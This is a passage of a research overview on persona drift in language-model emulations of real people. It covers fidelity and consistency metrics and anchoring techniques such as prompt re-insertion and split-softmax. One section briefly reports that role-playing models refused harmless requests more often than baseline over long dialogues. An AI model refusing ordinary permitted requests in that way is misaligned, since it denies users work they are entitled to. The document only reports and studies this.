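# Anchoring a language-model emulation of a real person during long use

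## What an emulation of a person is and why it drifts

An emulation of a person is a language model that answers questions and works through decisions as a particular real person, called the original, would. People have built emulations of researchers, of the dead and of themselves, almost always from text such as papers, diaries and chat logs. During long use, an emulation tends to revert to the default character of the underlying chatbot. This is called persona drift, and an anchor is any technique used during the emulation's use to limit it. A good anchor brings the emulation's answers closer to those the original would give. An anchor that only makes the answers more consistent with each other can look just as good, because consistency is far easier to measure.

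A language model produces text one token, or chunk of a few characters, at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the preceding text. That text must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. The window holds the conversation so far and usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from whoever deploys the model. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while people talk to it. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

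After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the model as having learned to simulate a large cast of characters. Further training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant is the default persona, and anyone building an emulation has to add another persona on top of it.

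### Building an emulation

The lightest method is a persona prompt, a text at the start of the context that tells the model whom to emulate. It can be as short as a line or as long as a book. For *Sideloading*, Turchin (2024) wrote about 300,000 tokens of facts about himself and ranked them by how well each predicts his behaviour, with nationality and mother tongue near the top and the name of a school teacher near the bottom. A separate file of memories, mostly fifteen years of diaries, added another 800,000 tokens. He argues that facts that shape everyday conduct belong in the prompt, because the model takes all of it into account, while memories can be kept in a searchable store and retrieved when a question requires them. After about a month's work, he estimated that the emulation's answers about his life were 70 percent correct, its style was 20 percent accurate and its original insights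 were near zero. These are one man's estimates of a model of himself, made with 2024 language models, but they suggest that facts are much easier to reproduce than thought.

A builder can also put the original's writings into the context. *DeepConnect* (Feng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to help scientists find collaborators in other fields. When a user picks a candidate, the system gives GPT-5.1 the candidate's name, research domains and the abstracts of all their publications. It instructs the model to answer only from those records and to acknowledge topics outside them. The user can then rehearse a first conversation with the simulated candidate. Twelve researchers tried the system and rated the rehearsals 4.75 out of 5 for probing the limits of a candidate's knowledge. One of them pressed a simulated researcher on data sharing and got a cautious reply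 that matched privacy concerns in the real researcher's papers. However, the paper reports no comparison with what the real researchers would have said, and each participant had only twenty minutes of free exploration, which left little time for drift to appear.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Project MIRI as a Service*, a forum post named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, proposes collecting everything a person has written, fine-tuning the strongest available model on it, and repeating the process whenever a better model comes out. A reader suggested a check that DeepConnect lacks: ask the emulation and the researcher it imitates the same questions, compare their answers, and have the researcher rate the emulation.

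People disagree about how well a prompt alone can make a model imitate a person. In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2026) argues that putting 100,000 tokens of his writing in the context will not make a chatbot write like him. GPT-3, released in 2020, seemed to him to have a better grasp of "Gwern" than GPT-5.5 Pro, although the newer model is far more capable and has had access to millions more tokens of his prose. He thinks examples in the context mostly help a model find patterns it learned in training, rather than teach it new ones, and that the training that produced the Assistant has made some of those patterns harder to reach. He offers no controlled test, but he is one of the few people who can judge an imitation of him.

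### Why emulate a researcher

Much of the interest comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. People want the judgment of a small number of its researchers on far more problems than those researchers have time for. *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2025), a forum post about one of the field's founders, proposes giving a person's writings to a top model and building teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers. It suggests that a digital Yudkowsky could, for example, run millions of tests against each new AI model. One person replied that they often have models comment on drafts as Yudkowsky, but that the comments lack the unusual insight that made his opinion worth having.

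An earlier proposal, *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, notes that finished papers reveal little of how researchers reached their results, so it recommends that researchers save their document histories, screen recordings, meetings and spoken commentary as training data. Its author expects a model that imitates humans to level off at or below human ability. The gain would come from speed and from running many copies.

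Copies of a model can do research without imitating anybody. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 separate workspaces, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had devised training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure that public benchmarks can measure. Where a benchmark can score the result, the default persona may be enough. The case for emulating a named person rests on questions that no benchmark scores, such as which problem deserves a year's work or what is wrong with a plausible argument. An emulation that has drifted back to the default persona no longer offers that person's judgment on them.

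### A hundred rounds of dialogue

Most tests of role-playing models stop after one question and one answer. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. The models were from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 families. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and the sitcom manager Michael Scott. As a baseline, each model also went through the same dialogues with no persona.

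Half of the dialogues were "persona-directed" interviews about the character's childhood, values and favourite books. The other half were goal-oriented and consisted of messages that real users had sent to chatbots, asking for a shortbread recipe, a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon or an explanation of how kidneys work. An emulated researcher would spend most of its working time in goal-oriented conversations.

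Running a new hundred-round conversation for every test question would have cost too much. The team therefore generated the long dialogues in advance and took ten evenly spaced prefixes of each, from an empty history to the full 102 rounds. They then placed each prefix in front of every question in several test sets, so that the model answered as if the question had come up at that moment. Write *p* for the persona prompt, *h*ₖ for the first *k* rounds of dialogue, *x* for a question from the test set *D*, *f* for the model and *s* for the scoring rule. The score after *k* rounds is the mean

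M(k) = (1/|D|) · Σ s( f(p, hₖ, x) ), summed over all x in D.

The persona prompt and questions are the same for every *k*, so changes in M(k) come from the dialogue history.

A judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers against a written rubric, did most of the marking. It rated every reply in the long dialogues from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the character's background, for style and for staying in character. One researcher marked 250 items by hand as a check. Agreement between human and judge, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 overall. It was 0.96 for recognising refusals, 0.44 for answers to questions about the character and only 0.12 for the quality of answers to general requests. The results for the quality of answers to general requests therefore deserve less trust.

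All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and they fell further in the goal-oriented ones. This difference remained when the team compared dialogues with the same amount of text. In a personality interview, the models' traits moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model without a persona as the number of rounds increased. Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise also got worse, though the type of dialogue made no significant difference to them. Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined significantly.

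Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured what they call persona fidelity. Lestat is fictional and can't be asked what he would have said, so the ratings rely on written descriptions of him. An emulation of a living person may drift from that person at a different rate.

### Where the answers go

In the same study, the team used a text-mining tool to find sets of words that distinguished persona answers from baseline answers. "Magnificent" marked the boastful hunter Gaston, and "As an AI" marked the baseline. As the dialogues lengthened, the persona's patterns became rarer and the baseline's more common. By the last round, the tool found 41 percent fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start (95 percent confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7). After 102 rounds of interview, one model playing Lestat answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

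Refusals of harmful requests followed the same pattern. The personas at first refused less often than the baseline, then converged on its rate over time. Their refusals of harmless requests, however, started above the baseline rate and rose further in the interviews.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona drifts because of dilution: the persona prompt stays the same length while the dialogue around it grows, and the model returns to the habits it learned in training. Other researchers have linked the drift to attention decay, a decline in the weight a model gives to its earliest text. They have also found a direction in models' internal activations, called the Assistant Axis, that tracks how close a model is to its default persona.

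Drift does not always occur. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters through the replay of whole stories. With an explicit persona description in the context, average scores for knowledge, relations and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median trend over a replay was flat for every model. Without the description, the same models first inferred the character from the story, then drifted away from that character as the transcript grew. The description affected decisions as well as tone. For example, a model given one character's persona investigated and confronted people in situations where it otherwise waited or approached cautiously. Stories and interviews involve the character at every turn, unlike a request for a recipe, which probably explains part of the contrast with the goal-oriented dialogues. Newer models may explain some of the rest.

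A pull toward the default Assistant does not explain every failure. For example, *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* (2026) reports that its emulation of Kiriluk, whose brain is in cryopreservation, often loses memories and keeps returning to his unfinished PhD.

Drift that has a direction differs from noise because averaging does not remove it. A run is one execution of an emulation from a fresh start. Suppose the emulation's error on some numerical judgment has a random part with variance σ², which differs from run to run, and a systematic part *b*, which does not. The average of *n* independent runs then has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. More runs shrink σ²/n but not b². Reversion to the default persona adds to *b*, so a hundred drifted runs can agree closely on an answer that the original person would reject. If a team emulates ten researchers because they disagree, the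 same reversion would make the ten emulations more alike.

Reversion is also hard to notice, because the replies remain competent. In the interview dialogues, the judge's marks for general requests even rose toward the baseline as the persona faded, though this is the measure on which judge and human agreed least. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a Socratic tutor that slips from asking questions into explaining. The explanations may be correct, but the student is no longer getting Socratic teaching. Similarly, an emulated researcher that had reverted would still make sensible comments on a research plan, and only someone who knew the original well would notice that it had left out an objection the real person would have raised.

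Five kinds of anchor are in use or under study. Re-insertion puts persona material back into the model's context during use. Retrieval finds passages in the original person's writings that bear on the current question and gives them to the model. Steering shifts the model's internal activations during text generation along a direction associated with a trait, role or person. Consultation periodically asks the original person a question and uses the answer to correct the emulation. Aggregation combines the answers of several independent runs into one.

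## Fidelity to the person and consistency with oneself

Anyone who applies one of these five anchors can check the result against the real person or against the emulation itself, using its earlier answers or the text that describes its persona.

Fidelity is agreement with the original on questions whose answers are not in the material the builder supplied. Let Q be a set of such questions, O(q) the original's answer to question q, and Eₖ(q) the emulation's answer after k rounds of dialogue. Let a(x, y) be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they do not. For numerical answers, a(x, y) can be 1 minus the distance between them divided by the range of possible answers. Fidelity after k rounds is then

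F(k) = (1/|Q|) · Σ a( Eₖ(q), O(q) ), summed over all q in Q.

Questions that test fidelity must come from outside the supplied material, because a model could otherwise score well by copying. If the context contains a researcher's review of a paper, the emulation can repeat the verdict. It is better to ask about a paper the researcher has never discussed in writing, but then somebody has to ask the researcher too, so measuring fidelity takes a lot of work.

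Consistency is cheaper. Its simplest form compares the emulation's later answers with its first ones:

C(k) = (1/|Q|) · Σ a( Eₖ(q), E₀(q) ), summed over all q in Q.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, give more elaborate versions for simulated patients, students and chat partners. They use a judge model J, where J(x, y) is 1 if y is consistent with x and 0 otherwise. For a persona prompt P and replies r₁ to r_T, they define

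prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) · Σ J(P, rₜ), summed over all t, and

line-to-line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), summed from t = 2, with the minimum over all earlier replies i.

Because the formula takes a minimum, a reply that contradicts even one earlier reply scores zero. For another measure, Q&A consistency, the judge takes diagnostic questions about the persona and compares the answers implied by the persona text with those implied by the dialogue so far. None of these formulas compares the emulation with the real person. If the persona prompt describes a researcher as sceptical of a method that the researcher now accepts, following the prompt makes the emulation less faithful to the researcher.

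### Twenty decisions

Suppose an emulation makes 20 yes-or-no decisions at the start of a project and faces the same 20 again after weeks of use. The original has privately decided all of them too. At the start, the emulation agrees with the original on 13. Without an anchor, it later repeats 14 of its own decisions and reverses 6. With an anchor, it repeats all 20. Self-agreement has gone from 14 to 20, yet agreement with the original can be 13 in every case:

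| Number of decisions | At the start | Later, without the anchor | Later, with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | agrees with original | agrees | agrees |
| 4 | disagrees | disagrees | disagrees |
| 3 | agrees | disagrees | agrees |
| 3 | disagrees | agrees | disagrees |
| Total in agreement | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The anchor saved three good decisions and preserved three bad ones.

Each reversal raises or lowers agreement with the original by one. Six reversals could have left the unanchored emulation's agreement anywhere between 7 and 19, while an emulation that reverses nothing stays at 13. In symbols, |F(k) − F(0)| ≤ 1 − C(k). High consistency therefore keeps fidelity close to its starting value, whatever that value was.

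Such consistency is worth having if the emulation started well. Drift tends to run toward the default persona, so most of the six reversals would probably move answers away from the person's, and an anchor that prevented them would keep the emulation closer to the person. However, the consistency score is 20 out of 20 both in that case and in the one in the table, so telling them apart requires the original person's answers.

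### Access, persona and judgment

An anchor may provide any of three things: knowledge access, a recognizable persona and judgment transfer. The terms come from *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026), a study of files compiled from experts' public work. When a user asks an emulated researcher whether to fund a new project, knowledge access lets the emulation cite a post in which the researcher criticised a similar project. A recognizable persona lets it answer in a way that colleagues would identify as the researcher's. Judgment transfer lets it reach the decision the researcher would have reached, even on a kind of project the researcher has never written about.

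People who want a researcher's opinion on new problems mostly need the emulation to match the researcher's judgment, which is harder to check than quotations or voice. Anyone can look up a quotation, and anyone who knows the researcher can say whether a paragraph sounds right. Users may therefore take a convincing voice as evidence that the emulation is faithful in other ways.

In an early experiment, described in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers to each from the model without selecting the best. They then asked 425 participants to pick Dennett's answer from the five. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work among them were right 51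 percent of the time, though the researchers had expected 80 percent.

Experts mistook a machine's answer for Dennett's about half the time. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than his. But being hard to distinguish from Dennett's answers did not make the machine's answers faithful to his views. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that some outputs were far from anything he would endorse, despite the style. An expert who has not seen Dennett's reply has to judge by plausibility, and a familiar style makes a wrong position seem more plausible.

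An emulation could also fail in the opposite way, making every choice as Dennett would but explaining its choices in the flat prose of a default chatbot. Experts would spot it at once despite its perfect fidelity.

More recent work has made the imitation game harder to win, but the game still doesn't test judgment. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had an interrogator chat for up to ten minutes with two anonymous participants, a person the interrogator knew and an impersonator. Each group was given a topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The team also built a language-model impersonator of one of the paper's authors, which drew on ten years of that author's messages. When the system competed with one of the author's friends, interrogators took it for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author, they identified the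 real person in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26).

In rounds with only human players, interrogators said they relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts, which are cues to who is speaking. The system can therefore win without rescuing the elephant the way the author would.

Some evidence suggests that different techniques work better for reproducing a person's voice and their opinions. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate study, the Individual Turing Test, in which acquaintances of a volunteer ranked candidate replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Fine-tuning better captured everyday chat style, while methods based on retrieval and memory did better on personal opinions and preferences. None of the methods fooled acquaintances, but all did much better with strangers, so a measure of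 how hard an emulation is to detect depends partly on whether the judges know the person.

### The human ceiling

When a person answers the same questions a few weeks apart, some answers will change because the person was unsure, read a question differently or was in another mood. It would be unfair to expect an emulation to match one set of the person's answers more closely than the person does. Researchers therefore measure retest agreement R, the agreement between the person's answers on the two occasions, and report the ratio F/R.

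In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe the largest public dataset for this. They surveyed 2,058 people in the United States in four waves, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. To build a "digital twin" of each participant, they gave a language model the person's answers to questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. They held back 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgment and a study of what people would pay for products. The participants answered those 88 questions again in the fourth wave, two to four weeks after their first answers.

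The twins' answers were 71.72 percent accurate on average, compared with 81.72 percent for the participants' own retest. Toubia and colleagues report a ratio of 87.67 percent. In an earlier study, Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85 percent on the same kind of ratio.

A ratio near 88 percent overstates how closely the twins match the participants, because random guessing already scores 59.17 percent on these questions. Many questions have only two options, and the accuracy formula gives partial credit for near misses. The twins scored 12.55 points above guessing and the retest scored 22.55 points above it, so the twins covered only about 56 percent of the distance between guessing and the participants' own repeatability.

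The retest figure is not a strict maximum either. Suppose a person answers a certain question yes 80 percent of the time and no 20 percent of the time, independently each time they are asked. Two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An emulation that always says yes will match the person's answer 80 percent of the time, which is higher than the person's own retest score. R is better understood as the score of a perfect copy whose answers vary as much as the original's.

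For an emulation meant for long use, a more important comparison is with the default persona, since that is where drift leads. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made it on a large scale. This team, which overlaps with the one that built the dataset, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and gave the same questions to the twins. The results, averaged across outcomes, were:

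| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model with no information about the person was 0.105 better than guessing, and giving it the person's answers to over 500 questions added another 0.014. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no persona than to those of the people they represented.

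Correlation improved more, which is possible because it depends on getting people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins' answers show that the second person feels less in control. For someone who wants one researcher's verdict, the size of the error matters more than the order.

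The twins often erred in the same direction. In an experiment on choices between lotteries, the participants were split, while every twin in the dataset took the safer option. About 45 percent of the participants refused a vaccine that carried a risk of its own, compared with 4 percent of the twins. Twins that all make the same choice would still score very well on consistency.

A builder can account for the default persona by measuring its agreement with the original, D, and reporting (F − D)/(R − D), where F is the emulation's agreement with the original and R is the original's agreement with themselves on a retest. In the example of the 20 decisions, the emulation agrees with the original on 13. Suppose the original repeats 17 of their own decisions on a retest and the default persona agrees with the original on 12. The emulation then scores 13/17, or 76 percent, before accounting for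 the default persona and (13 − 12)/(17 − 12), or 20 percent, after.

Presenting the same facts about a person in a different way seems to bring only small gains. Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen ways of building the twins. They supplied the answers as plain text, as structured data or as a summary, used different models, asked for step-by-step reasoning, had the model repeat each question before answering, and tried some fine-tuning. Every version scored between 67.9 and 71.9 percent. Peng and colleagues also tried other settings and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best average correlation they got was 0.232. Both studies built twins of survey respondents, so the results may not carry over to researchers with decades of published arguments.

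### Whether an anchor can add information

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Let X be everything the model already has, which includes its weights, the persona prompt and the conversation so far. Let Y be the original's answers to new questions, and let A be the anchor. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The argument then runs:

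1. The anchor is a function of X, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the person. An example is a summary of the persona that the model writes from its own prompt.
2. Processing cannot increase information. For any function t, I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y). This is the data processing inequality.
3. Adding the anchor to X does not help either, so I(X, A; Y) = I(X; Y). Anyone who has X could have produced the anchor from it.
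4. The best possible prediction of Y from X and A together is therefore no better than the best possible prediction from X alone.

So an anchor made only from what the model already has cannot raise the highest fidelity attainable with that material. In *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, an introduction to information theory, Chodrow (2017) similarly concludes that processing data can make a computation manageable or reduce the effect of noise, but cannot substitute for having enough relevant data.

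In a real case, the first step is the most open to dispute, because it is often unclear what information the model already has. A model may have been trained on a researcher's essay but kept only a rough trace of it in its weights. The full essay is then not a function of X, so supplying it adds information, unless it is already in the context.

The main objection is that all four steps are correct but don't matter much. The conclusion is about the best prediction anyone could make from X with unlimited computation, and an emulation a hundred rounds into a conversation may fall far short of that. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information for an observer who can use only a limited family of predictors, V. The measure is I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X), where H_V is the lowest average surprise that any predictor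 in V can achieve. With no limits on V, it reduces to ordinary mutual information.

When a reader has limited computation, processing can increase the information they can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message that would reveal an opponent's plans. The encrypted and plain versions contain the same information in the ordinary sense, but the message is almost useless to a reader who cannot break the code until it is decrypted. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from only their rules and a simple learning procedure. By the usual measures, it learned almost no information. They take this as a sign that those measures leave out what matters to an observer with limited computation.

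Something similar happens with ordinary prompts. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven models the same prompt twice in a row, which adds no information. With reasoning turned off, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and fell significantly in none. When asked to find the 25th name in a list of 50, one model improved from 21.33 to 97.33 percent accuracy. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the improvement came from repeating the content.

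Leviathan and colleagues attribute the gain to the order in which language models process text. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so when a list comes before the question, the model processes the list without access to the question. When the prompt is repeated, the second copy of the list can draw on the question. Losing the influence of a persona prompt over a long conversation is a different problem, and they left multi-turn conversations for future work. With step-by-step reasoning, the benefit almost disappeared, with 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 results that showed no clear difference. They note that reasoning often begins by restating the prompt. An emulation that reasons before it answers may therefore already get some of the benefit of a reminder.

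Still, the objection is sound. An anchor can bring back information that the model has but has stopped using, and if this lapse is what causes drift, fidelity could improve a lot. But such an anchor cannot correct a mistake in the persona prompt or fill a gap in it.

Anchors therefore either restore access to what the model already has or add new evidence. Re-insertion and steering restore access when they rely on persona material the model already has, or on patterns in its own activations. Aggregation also restores access, because its runs all draw on the same material. Consultation adds evidence, because the model did not already have the original's answer to a new question. Retrieval can do either, depending on whether the model already has the passages it finds.

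A fresh emulation with the same persona prompt is a useful control for telling whether an anchor undoes drift or adds new evidence about the person. An anchor that only undoes drift should help late in a long conversation and do little at the start, while new evidence should help at both points. The comparison is imperfect because repeating a prompt improved answers even without a long conversation before it. A cleaner check is to ask about a subject on which the original has recently changed their mind, and which the supplied material doesn't mention. Consulting the original on that subject can supply the new view, but an anchor that only restores access to the supplied material can't.

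## Putting persona material back into the context

The simplest anchor is to show the model its persona text again. Someone who opened a conversation with a 4,000-token description of a researcher can later paste in the description again or a short reminder of it. This can only restore the model's access to a text it already has.

### Attention decay

When a language model chooses a token, its attention gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. The weights add up to 1, so the persona prompt's share shrinks as the dialogue's share grows. If every token had equal weight, a 4,000-token prompt would get 3.8 percent of the attention after 100,000 tokens of dialogue. Adding a second copy of the prompt would raise the combined share to 7.4 percent.

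An early study, *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), looked for this effect in real models. The team gave two copies of a chatbot each its own system prompt and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. Many of the prompts were simple instructions such as "Always reply in French", so a short program could score how well the model followed them. To test a given round, the team replaced the other chatbot's message with a fixed question, such as what the model does in London as a tourist. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on, and it began to follow its partner's. It also drifted when its partner had no system prompt.

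In a smaller model of the same family, Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention that fell on the system prompt. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Length alone would have made it fall steadily, so the other party's messages seem to cause most of the drop. This is consistent with the team's mathematical analysis of a simplified model, which treats tokens as directions in space and shows that the tokens a model writes stay close to the directions in its prompt, while a user's tokens can point anywhere. The measurements came from a single attention head, one of the many components that compute attention, and showed only that attention decay and persona drift happen together. Li and colleagues present the causal link as a hypothesis.

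Their remedy, split-softmax, leaves the text alone and changes the weights. Let αᵢ be the attention on token i, and let π be the total attention on the system prompt. For a chosen k between 0 and 1, the method replaces each weight with

α′ᵢ = αᵢ · π^k / π, if token i is in the system prompt, and

α′ᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − π^k) / (1 − π), if it is not.

The new weights still add up to 1, but the prompt's share changes from π to π^k. With k = 0.5, the prompt's share of attention rises from 4 to 20 percent, and the conversation's share falls from 96 to 80 percent.

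Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Both methods made the model follow its instructions better, but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge when applied more strongly. For the same drop in score, split-softmax did as well as repetition or better, and it used no extra space in the context window. However, split-softmax was stronger early in a conversation and repetition was stronger later, when a long-running emulation needs help. Repetition also works through any chat interface, whereas split-softmax requires access to the model's internals.

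### Earlier replies as examples

The context also contains the model's own replies, and models tend to keep behaving as they did in those replies. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, gave four Gemma and Llama models conversations of up to 50 turns. They edited the earlier replies so that all obeyed an instruction or all broke it. Whether the earlier replies obeyed the instruction affected the models' behavior more than whether the instruction appeared once, in every user message or not at all. The two smaller models mostly obeyed an instruction they had never seen if the earlier replies did. The larger ones depended more on the instruction itself.

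In an emulation, then, each reply in the default chatbot's voice becomes an example for the next one, and re-inserting the persona leaves those examples in place. Robinette and colleagues tested several repairs on conversations in which the model had complied until a single lapse, five turns before the test. For Gemma2 27B in 50-turn conversations, the results were:

| Repair after a lapse | Instruction followed |
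|---|---|
| None | 31.8% |
| Another model rewrites the faulty reply | 40.0% |
| The next user message repeats the instruction | 76.4% |
| A summary replaces the conversation, followed by the instruction | 79.3% |

Repeating the instruction did far more than removing the bad example. But most of the gain came from instructions about style, such as answering in bullet points. Compliance with these rose from 1.5 to 87.7 percent, while compliance with the rest, mostly bans on particular words or letters, rose from 58.0 to 66.7 percent. The smaller Gemma 7B gained less than four percentage points overall. These instructions are much cruder than a persona, but the results suggest that repetition may restore an emulated researcher's manner more easily than the researcher's refusal to say certain things.

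### Choosing what to insert

The shortest insertion is a reminder that a persona exists, which relies on the model to find the details in its original prompt. Re-inserting the whole prompt puts those details right next to the reply. Excerpts from the person's writings show how the person argues, which a description can only summarise. A correction is a note about one behaviour that has slipped, for example that the emulated researcher has stopped asking what evidence would change their mind. It requires a person or another model to notice the slip first.

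A system can also rewrite the persona text during a conversation. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a "memory anchor" that holds a character's identity, speaking style, values and recent commitments. Every ten turns, a language model updates it from the latest dialogue. The emulation then works from the updated anchor and the most recent messages instead of the full history. In 100-turn dialogues with eight fictional characters, a judge model rated this version 4.48 out of 5 for fidelity to the character, compared with 3.61 for a fixed prompt with the full history. In a second test, four models played the party game Werewolf with assigned personality traits. The updated anchor reduced drift in those traits for three models and slightly increased it for the fourth.

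The refreshed version also discards old dialogue, so some of the gain may come from the shorter context, as it may have with the summaries in the previous experiment. Rewriting can also introduce errors about the person. If the emulation states a view that the person would reject, the next update can record it as one of the person's beliefs. Rewriting can also lose details. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability 0.98, the detail has an 82 percent chance of surviving ten rewrites and a 13 percent chance of surviving a hundred. Re-inserting the original text each time avoids both problems.

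### Timing

A builder can reinsert the persona material on a fixed schedule, whenever a measurement suggests that the emulation has drifted, or just before an important question. The best choice depends partly on whether drift keeps growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025) that it levels off. They had models play customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and measured how far each model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 given the same goal and conversation. The gap stayed within a narrow band. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average gap by 6 to 12 percent, though drift sometimes resumed afterwards.

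To estimate the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change in the gap from one turn to the next as a straight line:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ.

Drift settles at −a/b, where the change is zero, and the paper interprets a negative b as a force pulling the model back. For the two Llama models without reminders, b was −1.05 and −1.43. But pure noise around a fixed average would also produce a value near −1, so the fit is weak evidence for such a force. In the same analysis, reminders lowered the estimated settling level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The conversations were short, and GPT-4.1 was the reference for correct behaviour, so a model could score well by behaving like another chatbot.

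### Position and cost

A reminder seems to work best at the end of the context, just before the reply. Lavrenko (2026), in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, gave seven models 300 medical questions and an instruction to reason under eight headings. With the instruction only in the system message, 88.8 percent of responses passed all eight automatic checks. Adding a second copy before the question raised this to 91.5 percent, and placing the second copy after the question instead raised it to 94.5 percent. Three copies gave 93.2 percent, lower than the best result with two.

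The average accuracy of the final answers was 60.21 percent with either one copy or two, although the second copy changed how the models laid out their reasoning. Lavrenko tested single questions and so did not measure drift, but the result is another reason to check an emulation's decisions as well as its manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) also supports checking both, because it found that a short persona reminder repaired the format of answers no better than a placebo anchor, an inserted text of the same form with no persona content.

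A builder can keep each insertion in the context or remove it after the next reply. If a builder inserts a 4,000-token persona prompt after every 10,000 tokens of dialogue and keeps each copy, the copies take up 4,000/14,000, or about 29 percent, of the added text. A 200,000-token window that also begins with the prompt then has room for 140,000 tokens of dialogue, compared with 196,000 without the inserted copies. A 30-token reminder on the same schedule would take up 0.3 percent of the added text. Turchin's 300,000-token description of himself would take up 97 percent, so anyone with a persona prompt that long has to select from it.

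If the builder deletes each copy after one reply, the window never holds more than two copies, the original and the temporary one, but the builder gives up any lasting effect a kept copy might have. Li and colleagues' repeated prompts took up a substantial part of the window, and they worked better than the other methods late in a conversation. Nobody seems to have compared kept and temporary copies directly.

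### Twenty-eight turns about a school day

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of insertions. In it, models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. The persona prompt was a paragraph of symptoms, such as losing focus partway through a project and interrupting others. In one version the symptoms occurred often, and in the other they occurred sometimes. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student, and DeepSeek also played the friend, who mostly asked short follow-up questions.

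Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each side. After every four turns, the same four models, without seeing the persona prompt, rated the student's latest messages on 18 items from a clinical scale for adult ADHD. Each item scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 54. The models agreed closely, and their average rating had a reliability of 0.97 out of 1.

Leins and colleagues compared six conditions, with 25 conversations for each combination of condition, model and persona version, or 1,200 in all. One condition had no anchor. In two others, the student model received a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in its system prompt, and in another two it received the whole persona prompt again. For each of these texts, one condition inserted it after turns 8, 16 and 24, and the other inserted it only when the score had moved by about 4.3 points or more from its value at that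 conversation's first checkpoint.

The sixth condition used the same trigger, but a separate model, the monitor, wrote a new correction each time. The monitor received the persona prompt, the last four messages and a table comparing each item's current score with its score at the first checkpoint. It wrote two to four sentences telling the student model which behaviours to show more or less. In every condition, the inserted text stayed in the context for only one reply.

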